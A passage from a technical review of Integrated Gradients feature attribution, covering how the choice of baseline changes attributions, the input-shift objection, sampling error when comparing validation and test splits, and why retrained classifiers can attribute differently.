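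In *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024) studied 3D scans of Paris streets rather than photographs. Their network, RandLA-Net, assigns a class to every point in a scan. They applied IG to three classes (buildings, vegetation and road markings) and ran the same three checks with each of three baselines. In the first two, they tested whether the attributions changed after they randomised the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. In the third, they removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring points and tracked the predicted probability for the remaining ones.

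IG was sensitive to the weights and the labels, as it should be. But the removal test results and the maps both differed between baselines, and Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues call the method unstable in this respect. They base this on visible differences between the maps and on repeating the checks under each baseline, which again compares quality.

Integration error may account for some of this instability. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues followed earlier work on point clouds and used seven steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. With so few steps, the error can differ between baselines, because the straight path from each baseline to the input meets sharp changes in the network's gradient at different places.

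The removal tests also agreed better with the absolute attributions than with the signed ones. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues infer that IG finds the influential points but not whether they raise or lower the output. Another possible reason is that the sign depends on the baseline. It describes the effect of moving a feature from its baseline value to its actual value, so it can reverse when the baseline changes, as it did for word overlap in the hallucination detector. Removing a point from a scan is a different change from moving its features to their baseline values, and the two may change the output in opposite directions.

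## Is there a correct baseline?

No baseline is right for every purpose, but some are wrong for a particular purpose. In response, some researchers treat the baseline as part of the question, so changing the baseline changes the question. Others look for a single baseline they can justify, such as an input on which the classifier is neutral. Still others average attributions from many baselines.

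### The baseline as part of the question

The question "Why did the detector flag this answer?" is incomplete because it leaves out the comparison. The operators may want to know why this answer scored higher than a typical faithful one or than an empty one. These questions can have different correct explanations. In the linear detector, a word overlap of 20% raised the score compared with a baseline of 60% and lowered it compared with a baseline of zero.

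*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) extends this argument to attribution methods in general. It repeats an earlier comparison of methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and finds the same disagreement. It attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods measure an effect, not to some methods being better than others. Many methods measure effects relative to a baseline, including some whose formula sets the baseline without input from the user.

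In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a regression task, forecasting the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations that weather researchers use as a test case. Because the equations are known, they could check the network's explanations by putting the system's exact gradients into the IG formula in place of the network's, which gives the correct attribution for a given baseline. They built similar references for plain gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input.

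The seven explanation methods and three references fell into three groups, with one reference in each. IG and Shapley values, both using the system's mean state as the baseline, fell into the same group. Plain gradients had almost no correlation with the group based on gradients times input (−0.08 to 0.02 with signs kept). Since each group contains a reference computed from the true equations, errors in the network cannot explain the lack of correlation. Two correct sets of scores can therefore be unrelated if they measure different things. This evidence comes from comparing families of methods, but the same reasoning applies to two IG baselines.

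For a weather forecast, Higgs and colleagues suggest three possible baselines: the average weather for the date, to explain why the forecast is unusual for the season; a reference forecast, to explain why the two forecasts differ; or another run of the same forecasting system, to explain why the two runs diverged. They also warn that an average state may never occur in reality. A network trained on realistic states may behave oddly on such a state, and even a line between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones.

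*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) compares baselines for a particle physics network. The network separates simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark (the signal) from ten kinds of ordinary collision (the background). Physicists want to know what makes a signal event differ from the background, and a baseline of zeros does not represent the background. Some features can never be zero, an angle of zero is a particular direction, and a collision with all features at zero generally does not correspond to anything physical.

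Bardhan and colleagues therefore took about 20 events from each background process, computed IG from each of these 200 baselines, and averaged the results. In one version they used equal weights, and in the other they weighted each process by how often it occurs. They then averaged the attributions over 5,000 signal events.

Total transverse momentum ranked first with all three baselines. With the zero baseline, the top features did not include the lepton's momentum or the missing energy, although physicists expect both to be high in signal events. Individual jet masses ranked in the top five with the zero baseline and the equally weighted background baseline, even though they hardly separate signal from background. They ranked much lower with the frequency-weighted background baseline.

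Bardhan and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining the network on only the top k features from each. Features chosen with background baselines gave higher accuracy than those chosen with a zero baseline until k reached about 15. The two background versions differed only slightly. These results support using background baselines to find features that separate signal from background. They don't show that background baselines describe the original network more faithfully, because it may have relied on different features than the retrained ones.

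Treating the baseline as part of the question can also excuse real instability. A question stated in words rarely specifies a single baseline. "Compared with a typical faithful answer" could mean the mean of the faithful answers, their median, or one real answer from the middle of the data. If the top feature changes between these baselines, the attribution is unstable for the question the operators had in mind, and they cannot explain the change by saying that they asked different questions.

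### One justified baseline

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, agrees that the question should determine the reference, but treats one question as standard, namely why the model produced this output rather than its unconditional prediction, which is its average output before anything is known about the example. The paper is about Shapley values, which use a set of background examples in place of a baseline. For IG, completeness implies that answering this question requires a baseline at which the model's output equals its average output.

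The mean of the features may not meet this condition. Suppose half of all answers have a logit of −4 and half have a logit of 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02 and 0.88, which average 0.45. In a linear detector, the mean features give the mean logit of −1, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.27. An answer with a probability of 0.40 then gets attributions that sum to +0.13, even though its probability is 0.05 below the average. The problem disappears in a linear detector if the operators explain the logit instead, because the mean features give exactly the mean logit. In a nonlinear network, the mean features may give neither the mean logit nor the mean probability.

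More than one baseline can meet the condition. In the product example from the previous section, four baselines gave the same output but very different attributions for x₁.

For the standard question, Hentschel proposes using a localised part of the observed data instead of the whole training sample or a random subset. This limits the reference to inputs that occur in the data. If localising means keeping only the answers whose output is close to the average, few may remain. In the example above, none would remain, because every answer has a probability of 0.02 or 0.88.

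"Neutral" can also mean that the classifier has no preference between classes. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) adopts this definition, crediting it to Tan and colleagues. The method starts at the input and changes it step by step to move the network's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, integrating the gradients along the way. The user doesn't have to choose an input baseline, but each example gets its own endpoint. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the endpoint the method reaches, and the analyst has to check separately whether the prediction there is uniform. On six image networks, the method clearly improved one quality score and was competitive on the others.

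The two meanings of neutral can conflict. If a detector's average probability is 0.1, an output of 0.3 is well above average but well below an even split. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow other references, such as a tie between two chosen classes, for users who want a specific contrast, so the choice of reference again depends on the user's question.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for choosing the baseline by its input values rather than by the output it produces. They recommend an image of zeros because, they argue, everyone reads pixel values relative to zero. Their example is DETR, a network that finds objects in images and outputs a bounding box and a class score for each. It would be natural to measure the box from the origin of the coordinate system and the score from zero, but they argue that finding an image that produces a chosen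 output is almost impossible.

They concede that the network still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. If a class score is 0.3 for the black image and 0.9 for a photograph, the attributions explain only the increase of 0.6. Cui and Fan want to judge explanations by the error between the attributions and their target. If that target is the change in output from the baseline to the input, this is the same as the completeness check, which can detect a faulty calculation but can't identify the right baseline.

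A baseline can also come from expert practice. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026), a network infers physical activity from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signal. Getnet and colleagues use the resting ECG as the baseline because cardiologists compare recordings with it and no living heart produces an ECG of all zeros.

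When the baseline is a resting ECG, its tall spike may fall where the recording under study is flat. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then large, and the flat stretch can receive a high attribution just because the two recordings began at different points in the heartbeat. To avoid this, Getnet and colleagues tried every shift of the resting ECG within one heartbeat. For each shift, they multiplied the two signals point by point and added up the products, and they kept the shift whose sum was largest in absolute value. The highest attributions then fell on the P and T waves, two of the smaller waves in each heartbeat.

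This baseline is suitable for studying how exercise changes the ECG, but a single shift cannot correct for a change in heart rate. If the heart beats twice as fast during a run, half of the spikes in the running ECG still have no counterpart in the resting one. Another problem is that a resting ECG is neutral to a cardiologist but not necessarily to the network, which may confidently classify it as rest.

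### Averaging over many baselines

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′)] ≈ (1/n) × Σₖ IGᵢ(x; x⁽ᵏ⁾), with k running from 1 to n

E is the average over baselines x′ from a reference distribution, usually the training data, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th sampled baseline. Expected gradients attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines, which using the feature mean as the baseline did not guarantee. To save computation, the method can draw a random point on each line between baseline and input instead of integrating along it, but this adds another source of sampling noise.

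In a linear classifier, averaging over baselines gives the same result as using their mean as a single baseline, because wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) averages to wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean. This is no longer true when features interact. For F = x₁x₂, averaging the formula from the previous section gives

EG₁ = (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂)/2 − c/2 and EG₂ = (x₂ − μ₂)(x₁ + μ₁)/2 − c/2

μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two features over the baselines, and c is their covariance, which is positive if the features tend to be high together. The first term in each formula is the IG attribution with the mean as the baseline.

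Suppose the input is again (2, 3), and the baselines (0, 3) and (2, 0) are equally likely. The first baseline gives the whole output of 6 to x₁ and the second gives it to x₂, so expected gradients gives each feature 3. The mean baseline, (1, 1.5), gives each feature only 2.25. The remaining 0.75 for each feature comes from the covariance of −1.5 between the two features across the baselines.

The two features do tie on average over this reference distribution, but not at either baseline. An analyst who sees only the average would conclude that they always matter equally. The standard deviation across baselines reveals the difference, since it is 3 for each feature's attribution, as large as the average.

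The tie also depends on the mix of baselines. If three quarters of the reference examples are (0, 3), the attributions become 4.5 and 1.5, and x₁ ranks first. Drawing more baselines reduces the sampling noise but doesn't determine which mix to use. With the equal mix, the standard error of the average attribution is 3/√n, which is 0.95 for 10 baselines, 0.3 for 100 and 0.03 for 10,000. As n grows, the average for x₁ approaches 3 with the equal mix and 4.5 with the other.

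In the particle physics study, the equal and frequency-based weights define two such mixes, which also differ in sampling noise. Each process has about 20 events, so if two common processes split nearly all the weight equally, the weighted average would effectively use about 40 baselines instead of 200.

Baselines can be constructed instead of sampled from the data. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) builds a set of them from the coalitions in the Shapley value, which are the groups of features treated as present while the others are absent. The baselines (0, 3) and (2, 0) are examples, since each is the input with one feature set to zero.

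Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that expected gradients treats good and bad baselines alike. They give each baseline a weight:

WGᵢ(x) = Σₖ wₖ × IGᵢ(x; x⁽ᵏ⁾), with weights that sum to 1

To find a baseline's weight, they rank the features by their attributions from that baseline and mask them in that order, replacing each with a neutral value. They count how many features they must mask before the class score falls to a set fraction of its original value. The weight is inversely proportional to this count, so a baseline gets more weight if masking fewer of its top features is enough.

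Tran and colleagues report improvements of 10–35% over expected gradients on their main metrics, using five image networks, two photograph collections and 5 to 10 baselines per image. One of these metrics, the deletion test, is close to the criterion that sets the weights, so some improvement on it is expected. The gains are not independent evidence that the favoured baselines are more correct.

They also prove that weighting reduces variance, but the proof assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the attribution from that baseline. The actual weights come from the masking count, and a baseline with a low count need not have a low variance. The assumption would also have to hold for every feature, although each baseline has only one weight.

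Weighting does not resolve the product example. With either baseline, masking the top feature with a zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so both baselines have a count of 1 and equal weights. Weighting also makes attributions harder to compare between datasets. The weights depend on the input, so the attributions of two examples can start from different average outputs even when both use the same set of baselines. With expected gradients, a fixed reference set gives every example the same starting point.

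### The input-shift objection

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, questioned whether attributions that depend on a baseline are reliable. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every image, but IG with a baseline of zeros produced different attributions for them.

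Suppose a pixel in a linear network has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.8. With a baseline of zero, its attribution is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The shift changes its value to −0.2 and its attribution to 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change when a transformation does not affect the predictions, a requirement they call input invariance.

When they set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data, IG passed this test, because that value shifts with the rest of the data, from 0 to −1. But this baseline failed when they added a checkered pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network. The pattern appeared in the attributions. When they used a hand-drawn cat instead, the cat appeared in the attributions for a digit.

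The reply is that the baseline must be transformed in the same way as the data. In the shifted encoding, zero means white, so the first experiment compared a black baseline with a white one. If the baseline moves from 0 to −1, the pixel's attribution is 2 × (−0.2 − (−1)) = 1.6, as before. Likewise, the black baseline in the later experiments needs the checkered pattern or the cat added to it.

This works for any differentiable network. If m is the shift, the second network computes F₂(x) = F(x − m). Adding m to both the input and the baseline leaves the difference between them unchanged, and the second network has the same slopes along the shifted line as the first has along the original, so both factors in the IG formula stay the same. If the encoding also multiplies a feature by a constant, the difference is multiplied by that constant and the slope is divided by it, so their product is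 unchanged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this property, affine scale invariance, for a family of methods that includes the one IG is based on.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates affine scale invariance with temperature, whose attribution should not depend on whether the data are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This requires the baseline to be the same temperature in both units. A baseline of zero in each unit does not meet this requirement, because zero degrees Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that, among methods that follow a path on which no feature reverses direction, IG is the only one that has this property and also treats interchangeable features alike, given the paper's conditions on the function.

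The reply defends the IG formula but not baseline rules such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest pixel value". Cui and Fan's argument for zeros, for example, holds only in encodings where zero means black. Baselines sampled from the data avoid this problem if they go through the same preprocessing as the input, because any shift then applies to both. Kindermans and colleagues also suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift, but warn that this does not work for every transformation. They add that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text.

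## How far do attributions differ between validation and test data when the classifier stays the same?

When the classifier and baseline are fixed, an example has the same local attribution in every split, so only averages over examples can differ between validation and test data. For instance, if the operators of the hallucination detector move an answer from the validation file to the test file, the answer's five scores stay the same.

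If a local attribution changes in practice, something that should have been fixed was not. A common cause is standardising each split with its own statistics. Suppose validation answers have a mean of 300 words and test answers a mean of 350, both with a standard deviation of 100. A 400-word answer becomes 1.0 with the validation statistics but 0.5 with the test statistics. With a weight of 0.5 and a baseline of zero, its length attribution drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The classifier's output also changes, so comparing outputs reveals the mistake. Hardware can also change attributions. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) reports stark visual differences between Guided IG attribution maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU. Guided IG uses the gradients to choose its path, so a small rounding difference may change the path. Plain IG always follows the same straight line and should be less affected.

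### A global attribution is a sample mean

If the analyst wants to know how the classifier behaves on all the data it might receive, a global attribution from the n examples of one split is only an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different one. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, treat global scores this way. For a random sample of independent examples, the average is correct in expectation, and for large n its errors follow a normal distribution. Its standard error is

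SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's local attributions. Suppose a feature's absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each split has 150 examples. The standard error is 0.033 in each split and 0.046 for the difference between the two averages (√2 times as large). The averages can therefore differ by up to about 0.09 in 95% of cases even if both splits come from the same population.

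The order of two features in a split depends on the average difference between their absolute attributions. Suppose the true average difference is 0.03 and the per-example difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 150 examples, the average has a standard error of 0.5/√150 = 0.041, which is larger than the true difference. The wrong feature would rank first in about 23% of such splits. Two independent splits disagree if exactly one of them has the wrong order, which happens with probability 2 × 0.231 × 0.769, or about 36%.

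| Examples in each split | Standard error of the difference | One split has the wrong order | The two splits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.041 | 23% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.022 | 9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.001% | 0.002% |

Agreement between small splits is also weak evidence that their order is right. With 150 examples each, both splits have the same wrong order about 5% of the time, which is one in twelve of the cases where they agree. Enlarging only one split doesn't prevent disagreement. With 150 validation examples and 5,000 test examples, the test order is almost certainly right, but the splits still disagree 23% of the time because the validation order is wrong.

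These figures assume that the average difference is roughly normal, which fails for a feature that has a large attribution on only a few answers. If the count of numbers has an attribution of 5 on 1% of answers and 0 on the rest, its true average is 0.05. But 22% of random samples of 150 answers contain none of the answers where it matters, so their average is zero.

### Bootstrapping the average

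The bootstrap estimates sampling error without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst computes the local attributions once, then repeatedly draws n examples from the split with replacement and recomputes the global attributions and their order for each draw. Each draw keeps an example's attributions for all features together, which preserves the relations between them. Over 1,000 draws or more, the middle 95% of a feature's averages gives its interval, and the share of draws in which one feature outranks another shows how stable their order is. The bootstrap requires no further gradients, so it takes very little computation compared with IG itself.

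To compare two splits, the analyst repeatedly resamples each one separately and records the difference between their average attributions each time. If the 95% interval for this difference excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An analyst who checks many features should expect about one in twenty such intervals to exclude zero by chance.

Resampling adds noise that tends to lower rank correlations, so they need a slightly different procedure. The analyst can pool the validation and test examples, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the rank correlation between the groups. Repeating this many times gives the range of correlations to expect from chance. If the correlation between the actual splits is lower than 95% of the random ones, the splits probably differ by more than chance.

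Both procedures need independent units. If the detector's data contain several answers about the same source text, their attributions are probably similar, so 150 answers carry less information than 150 unrelated ones. With five answers for each of 30 texts and a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same text, the variance of the average triples, and the 150 answers give only as much precision as 50 independent ones. In the example above, the two splits would then disagree about 45% of the time instead of 36%. Resampling whole texts solves this problem. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, similarly resample students together with all their answers when assessing the accuracy of classifiers that predict whether a student will answer an exercise correctly. Their earlier draft treated overlapping runs as independent, which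 gave intervals they now consider too narrow.

The bootstrap can only reuse examples that are in the split. If the split contains none of the important answers for the rare feature above, every draw gives an average of zero, and the resulting interval has zero width around a wrong value.

### Testing the top of the ranking

An ordinary test for the difference between two averages assumes that the analyst chose the two features in advance. But the top feature is chosen because it scored highest, which can be partly luck. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this. For each lower-ranked feature, they assume that its true score equals the top feature's, then calculate the probability that the top feature would lead by at least as much as it did, given that it ranks first. The top feature passes the test if this probability is small for every other feature.

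When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test reduces to a simple comparison. The winner passes at an error rate of 5% if

(Aᵢ − Aⱼ) / √(sᵢ²/nᵢ + sⱼ²/nⱼ) > 1.96

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two global attributions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of the local ones, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of examples.

One of their two procedures checks the order of the top features. It tests the highest-ranked feature against all the rest, then the second against all those below it, and stops at the first failure. If it stops after two successes, the first two places are correct with at least the chosen probability, and the order further down is unconfirmed. The other procedure checks only which features belong in the top k, for a k the analyst fixes beforehand. It compares each top-k feature with every feature outside the top k and ignores the order within it.

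Goldwasser and Hooker also rearrange the inequality to estimate how many examples an analyst needs. For equal sample sizes, the answer is

n = (1.96 / (Aᵢ − Aⱼ))² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

This assumes that the scores of different features are independent, but global IG attributions usually aren't, because every feature's average comes from the same examples. For a single pair of features, the variance of the per-example difference can replace the sum sᵢ² + sⱼ². In the example above, that variance is 0.25, and the formula gives about 1,070 examples. At this size, the expected test statistic is 1.96, so the test would succeed only about half the time. A success rate of 80% requires about 2,180 examples.

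Their experiments concern a different source of noise, the random sampling that SHAP uses to estimate each local attribution. They used SHAP to explain neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. For 30 inputs from each dataset, they repeated the calculation 50 times and counted how often their procedures confirmed a wrong ranking. The error rate never exceeded the permitted level, even for a version of SHAP whose scores are not independent. But the confirmed rankings were often short. On a dataset of German credit applications, at an error rate of 5%, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Plain IG with a fixed baseline has no such noise in its local scores, so only their work on averages over a dataset applies to it.

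### When the inputs have shifted

When a difference is too large for chance, the most obvious explanation is that the two splits contain different kinds of input. For a linear classifier, a feature's average signed attributions on the two splits then differ by its weight times the difference between its means, whatever baseline the splits share. Suppose word overlap, which has a weight of −1.5, averages 0.6 in the validation answers and 0.5 in the test answers. Its average signed attribution is then 0.15 higher on the test data. If overlap has a standard deviation of 0.2 and each split has 150 answers, the standard error of this difference is 1.5 × 0.2 × √(2/150) = 0.035, so the difference is 4.3 standard errors. Testing the raw overlap values gives the same 4.3, because the weight multiplies both the difference and its standard error. Attributions for a linear classifier are therefore no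 better than the raw features at detecting a shift, but they also show its effect on the output, in this case 0.15 on the logit.

Average absolute attributions can also change when a feature varies more or less widely, depending on the baseline. For example, the earlier feature with a weight of 1 might be 0.4 or 0.6 equally often in validation data, but 0.2 or 0.8 equally often in test data. Its average absolute attribution would then rise from 0.1 to 0.3 with a baseline value of 0.5, but stay at 0.5 with a baseline value of 0. The signed average would stay the same with either baseline because the feature's mean is 0.5 in both splits.

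If each split uses its own mean as the baseline, the signed average of every feature's attributions in a linear classifier is zero, so comparing these averages can't reveal a shift in the means. Expected gradients has the same problem in any differentiable network if each split serves as its own reference set. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every IG attribution, so each feature's attributions cancel when averaged over all pairs of examples within a split. The signed averages are therefore zero on both validation and test data, however much the data differ.

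Using the validation examples as baselines for the test examples divides the change in the classifier's mean output among the features. By completeness, the signed average attributions add up to the mean output on the test data minus the mean output on the validation data. For example, suppose F = x₁x₂, all validation inputs are (2, 3) and all test inputs are (2, 6). With a baseline of (0, 0), both attributions double from 3 to 6, although x₁ is the same in both splits. With (2, 3) as the baseline for the test inputs, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6, the whole rise in output from 6 to 12.

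This example also shows that in a nonlinear classifier, a feature's attribution can change when the feature itself hasn't. It can even change when no single feature has. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each take the values 1 and 3 equally often in both splits, but always match in the validation data and always differ in the test data. With a baseline of (0, 0), the average attribution of each feature is half the average product, which is 2.5 on the validation data and 1.5 on the test data. Checking the features one at a time would reveal no shift. A new mix of subtasks can have this effect by changing how features occur together.

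IG doesn't use the true labels, except possibly to choose which output to explain. If the test set contains the same kinds of answer as the validation set but more of them are hallucinations, the detector's accuracy can therefore fall while its global attributions stay the same.

### When the validation data have already been used

Developers often use validation data to make decisions about the classifier, which can make the splits differ even when both were drawn at random. The clearest case is choosing features by their validation attributions. Suppose 20 features all have a true average absolute attribution of 0.30, and their validation scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.033. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, at about 0.36. On test data the same feature averages 0.30, and this apparent drop of a sixth arises only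 because the analyst picked the highest validation score. Reporting the top features of one split with their scores from the other avoids this bias.

Early stopping has a less direct effect. Training software saves the classifier at several points and keeps the version that does best on the validation data. This version probably fits the validation examples slightly better than new ones. In a linear classifier, the average attributions still differ by the weight times the difference in feature means, but the weight now depends partly on the validation sample, whereas the standard error assumes it was fixed in advance. Choosing among a few dozen saved versions should matter little with thousands of validation examples, but it could matter more if the developers tried hundreds of settings on a small validation set. Fresh examples from the source of the validation data can help show whether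 a difference comes from shifted inputs or from reusing the validation data. If they give the same attributions as the test data, the inputs have not shifted, and reuse is the likelier cause.

### What measurements exist

None of the studies discussed here directly compares the IG attributions of one fixed classifier on validation and test data. The closest measurement comes from Padi and colleagues, who used SHAP on ensembles of decision trees. Their classifiers use 13 features, such as the difficulty of the exercise and the student's earlier accuracy. Their two datasets come from the same tutoring platform and contain about 241,000 answers from 2009 and 2.6 million from 2012. Each run used 70% of the students for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and the validation score determined when training stopped.

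For every fitted classifier, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once on validation data and once on test data, using up to 5,000 answers. They then removed the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 features of each ranking, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on the test students. The two rankings gave identical accuracy at every step on both datasets. Removing different features is very unlikely to do that, so each set of top features was almost certainly the same on both splits. The test could not have detected a swap between the fourth and fifth features, or any change of order among the last four.

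Sampling theory would predict such close agreement here. On the 2012 data, exercise difficulty has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.594 and the second-ranked feature has 0.322, and both vary by less than 0.01 between runs. The smallest difference between adjacent features in the top five is 0.013, about three times the larger of their two standard deviations. The agreement might have been much lower with only a few hundred examples, or with features whose SHAP values were closer together.

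The study's rank correlations of 0.989 to 1.000 don't measure how attributions differ between validation and test data for the same classifier. The lowest, 0.989, is the agreement between two versions of SHAP applied to the same classifiers on the 2012 data. In the main comparison between runs, the average correlations were 0.992 to 1.000, but Padi and colleagues retrained the classifier for each run, so these figures compare different classifiers on different students. The runs also overlap. Any two independently shuffled training sets share about 70% of their students, and the shuffling rule produces only seven distinct divisions of the students across 15 runs. Padi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and add that they tested only global rankings, so an explanation for an individual student may still be unreliable. Retraining the classifier can change the explanation for the same student's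 answer even if the global ranking stays the same.

Highly correlated rankings also sometimes differed in their top features. When the researchers left out response time, which is unknown until the student has answered, the rankings on the 2009 data had an average correlation of 0.993 between runs. But the average overlap of the top five features was only 0.844, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. This is consistent with one of the five features differing in 14 of the 30 pairs of runs.

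Comparing splits cannot reveal a fault that all of them share. The original 2009 file repeated an answer once for every skill the exercise involved, so a student's recent accuracy often included the answer the classifier had to predict. Recent accuracy ranked first of the 13 features, with an average score of 1.384. After Padi and colleagues removed the duplicates, its score fell to 0.213 and it ranked fifth. Validation and test data taken from the faulty file would both have contained the leak, so recent accuracy could have wrongly ranked first on both.

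Agreement was lower in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues divided each of three datasets into five parts, trained a tree ensemble on four, computed SHAP values on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. The average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings from two parts was 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84 on the three datasets. The explained parts do not overlap, unlike the test sets of Padi and colleagues, but the classifier changes each time, and any two training sets share three quarters of their data. Because these correlations include the effect of retraining, rankings from a fixed classifier would probably agree at least as well across random parts of the same data.

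Agreement is again weaker among some features than the averages over all features suggest. The study focuses on 7 to 12 new features that measure how varied a connection's traffic is. Among these, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66 and varied widely between pairs of rankings. Bouke and colleagues explain this by the small number of features and the overlap in what they measure, which lets similar features trade places in the rankings. A single correlation of 0.57 among seven features is not far outside the range expected by chance, since correlations between random orderings of seven features have a standard deviation of 0.41. An analyst who wants to discuss a particular group of features should therefore measure agreement within that group.

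Both studies divided their data at random, which makes the splits as similar as possible. In the intrusion study, a classifier trained on network traffic from Monday to Thursday was also run, unchanged, on Friday's traffic, which contained attacks that were rare or absent earlier in the week. Using the conventional features, alone or combined with the new ones, it detected only 8% of the attacks, compared with more than 99% under random division. The published SHAP correlations cover only the random division, so they don't show how much the attributions changed on Friday. Padi and colleagues also mixed earlier and later answers in their training and test data, and they propose a split by date as the next step.

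## How much do attributions change when the classifier is retrained?

With a fixed classifier, an example has the same attributions in every split. Retraining can change them even if accuracy stays the same, because training data rarely determine which features a classifier has to use.

### Why equally accurate classifiers can use different features

One reason attributions change is that features are correlated. In the hallucination detector, longer answers usually contain more names. As an extreme case, suppose that length and name count, once rescaled, are equal on every answer. If both have the value x and their weights are w₁ and w₂, together they add (w₁ + w₂)x to the logit, so the training data can determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical logits on every answer. But when both features equal 0.5, IG with a baseline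 of zeros gives them attributions of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) respectively.

The random seed can determine which of these solutions training reaches. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one by an amount that depends on its feature's values. Two features with equal values get equal adjustments, so the difference between their weights never changes. If length starts at 0.5 and name count at −0.1, training ends at 1.3 and 0.7, and length ranks first. If the starting weights are swapped, name count ranks first. Penalising the squares of the weights would remove the ambiguity, because the even split has the smallest sum of squares. Penalising their absolute values would leave the ambiguity in place, because (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total.

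Real features are rarely identical. Suppose length and name count are standardised, normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.95. If the threshold is at the mean logit, the classifiers with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) assign the same class to about 90% of answers. One may fit slightly better, but a small training set may not be enough to determine which.

Even without correlated features, two deep networks can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently on the unfamiliar inputs between the baseline and an example, where IG takes its gradients.

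### Identical labels, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients. For any classifier with two labels and any continuous, bounded, piecewise differentiable function g, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, but whose score has the same gradient as g everywhere outside an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary.

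In their proof, Black and colleagues construct the second classifier from g. They divide the inputs into regions with a single label, then add a constant to g in each positive region to make it positive and subtract one in each negative region to make it negative. The sign of the resulting score gives the right label, and its gradient is still that of g because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. This score would jump at the boundary between regions, so within a distance ε/2 of the boundary they multiply it by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. This factor falls from 1 at distance ε/2 to 0 at the boundary, which makes the score continuous while keeping its sign.

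For example, suppose the label is positive whenever x₁ is above zero, and let g = sin(x₂). Outside the narrow band, the second classifier's score could be sin(x₂) + 1.1 when x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 1.1 when x₁ is negative. Its label depends only on x₁, but its score has zero slope in x₁ outside the band. A saliency map, which scores each feature by its gradient at the input, would give x₁ a score of zero on almost every example.

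This problem affects IG less when the baseline has the opposite label from the input, because the line between them then crosses the boundary. With the baseline (−1, 0) and the input (1, π/2), the score rises from −1.1 to 2.1. Crossing the band accounts for 2.2 of this rise, which IG attributes to x₁, and it attributes the remaining 1.0 to x₂. With the baseline (0.5, 0), which is on the same side of the boundary as the input, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.0. In both cases x₂ gets credit for raising the score, even though changing x₂ can't change the label.

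The theorem shows what is possible when only the labels are held fixed. Ordinary training also fits the probabilities, so experiments are needed to measure how far real networks usually differ.

### Saliency maps from hundreds of retrained networks

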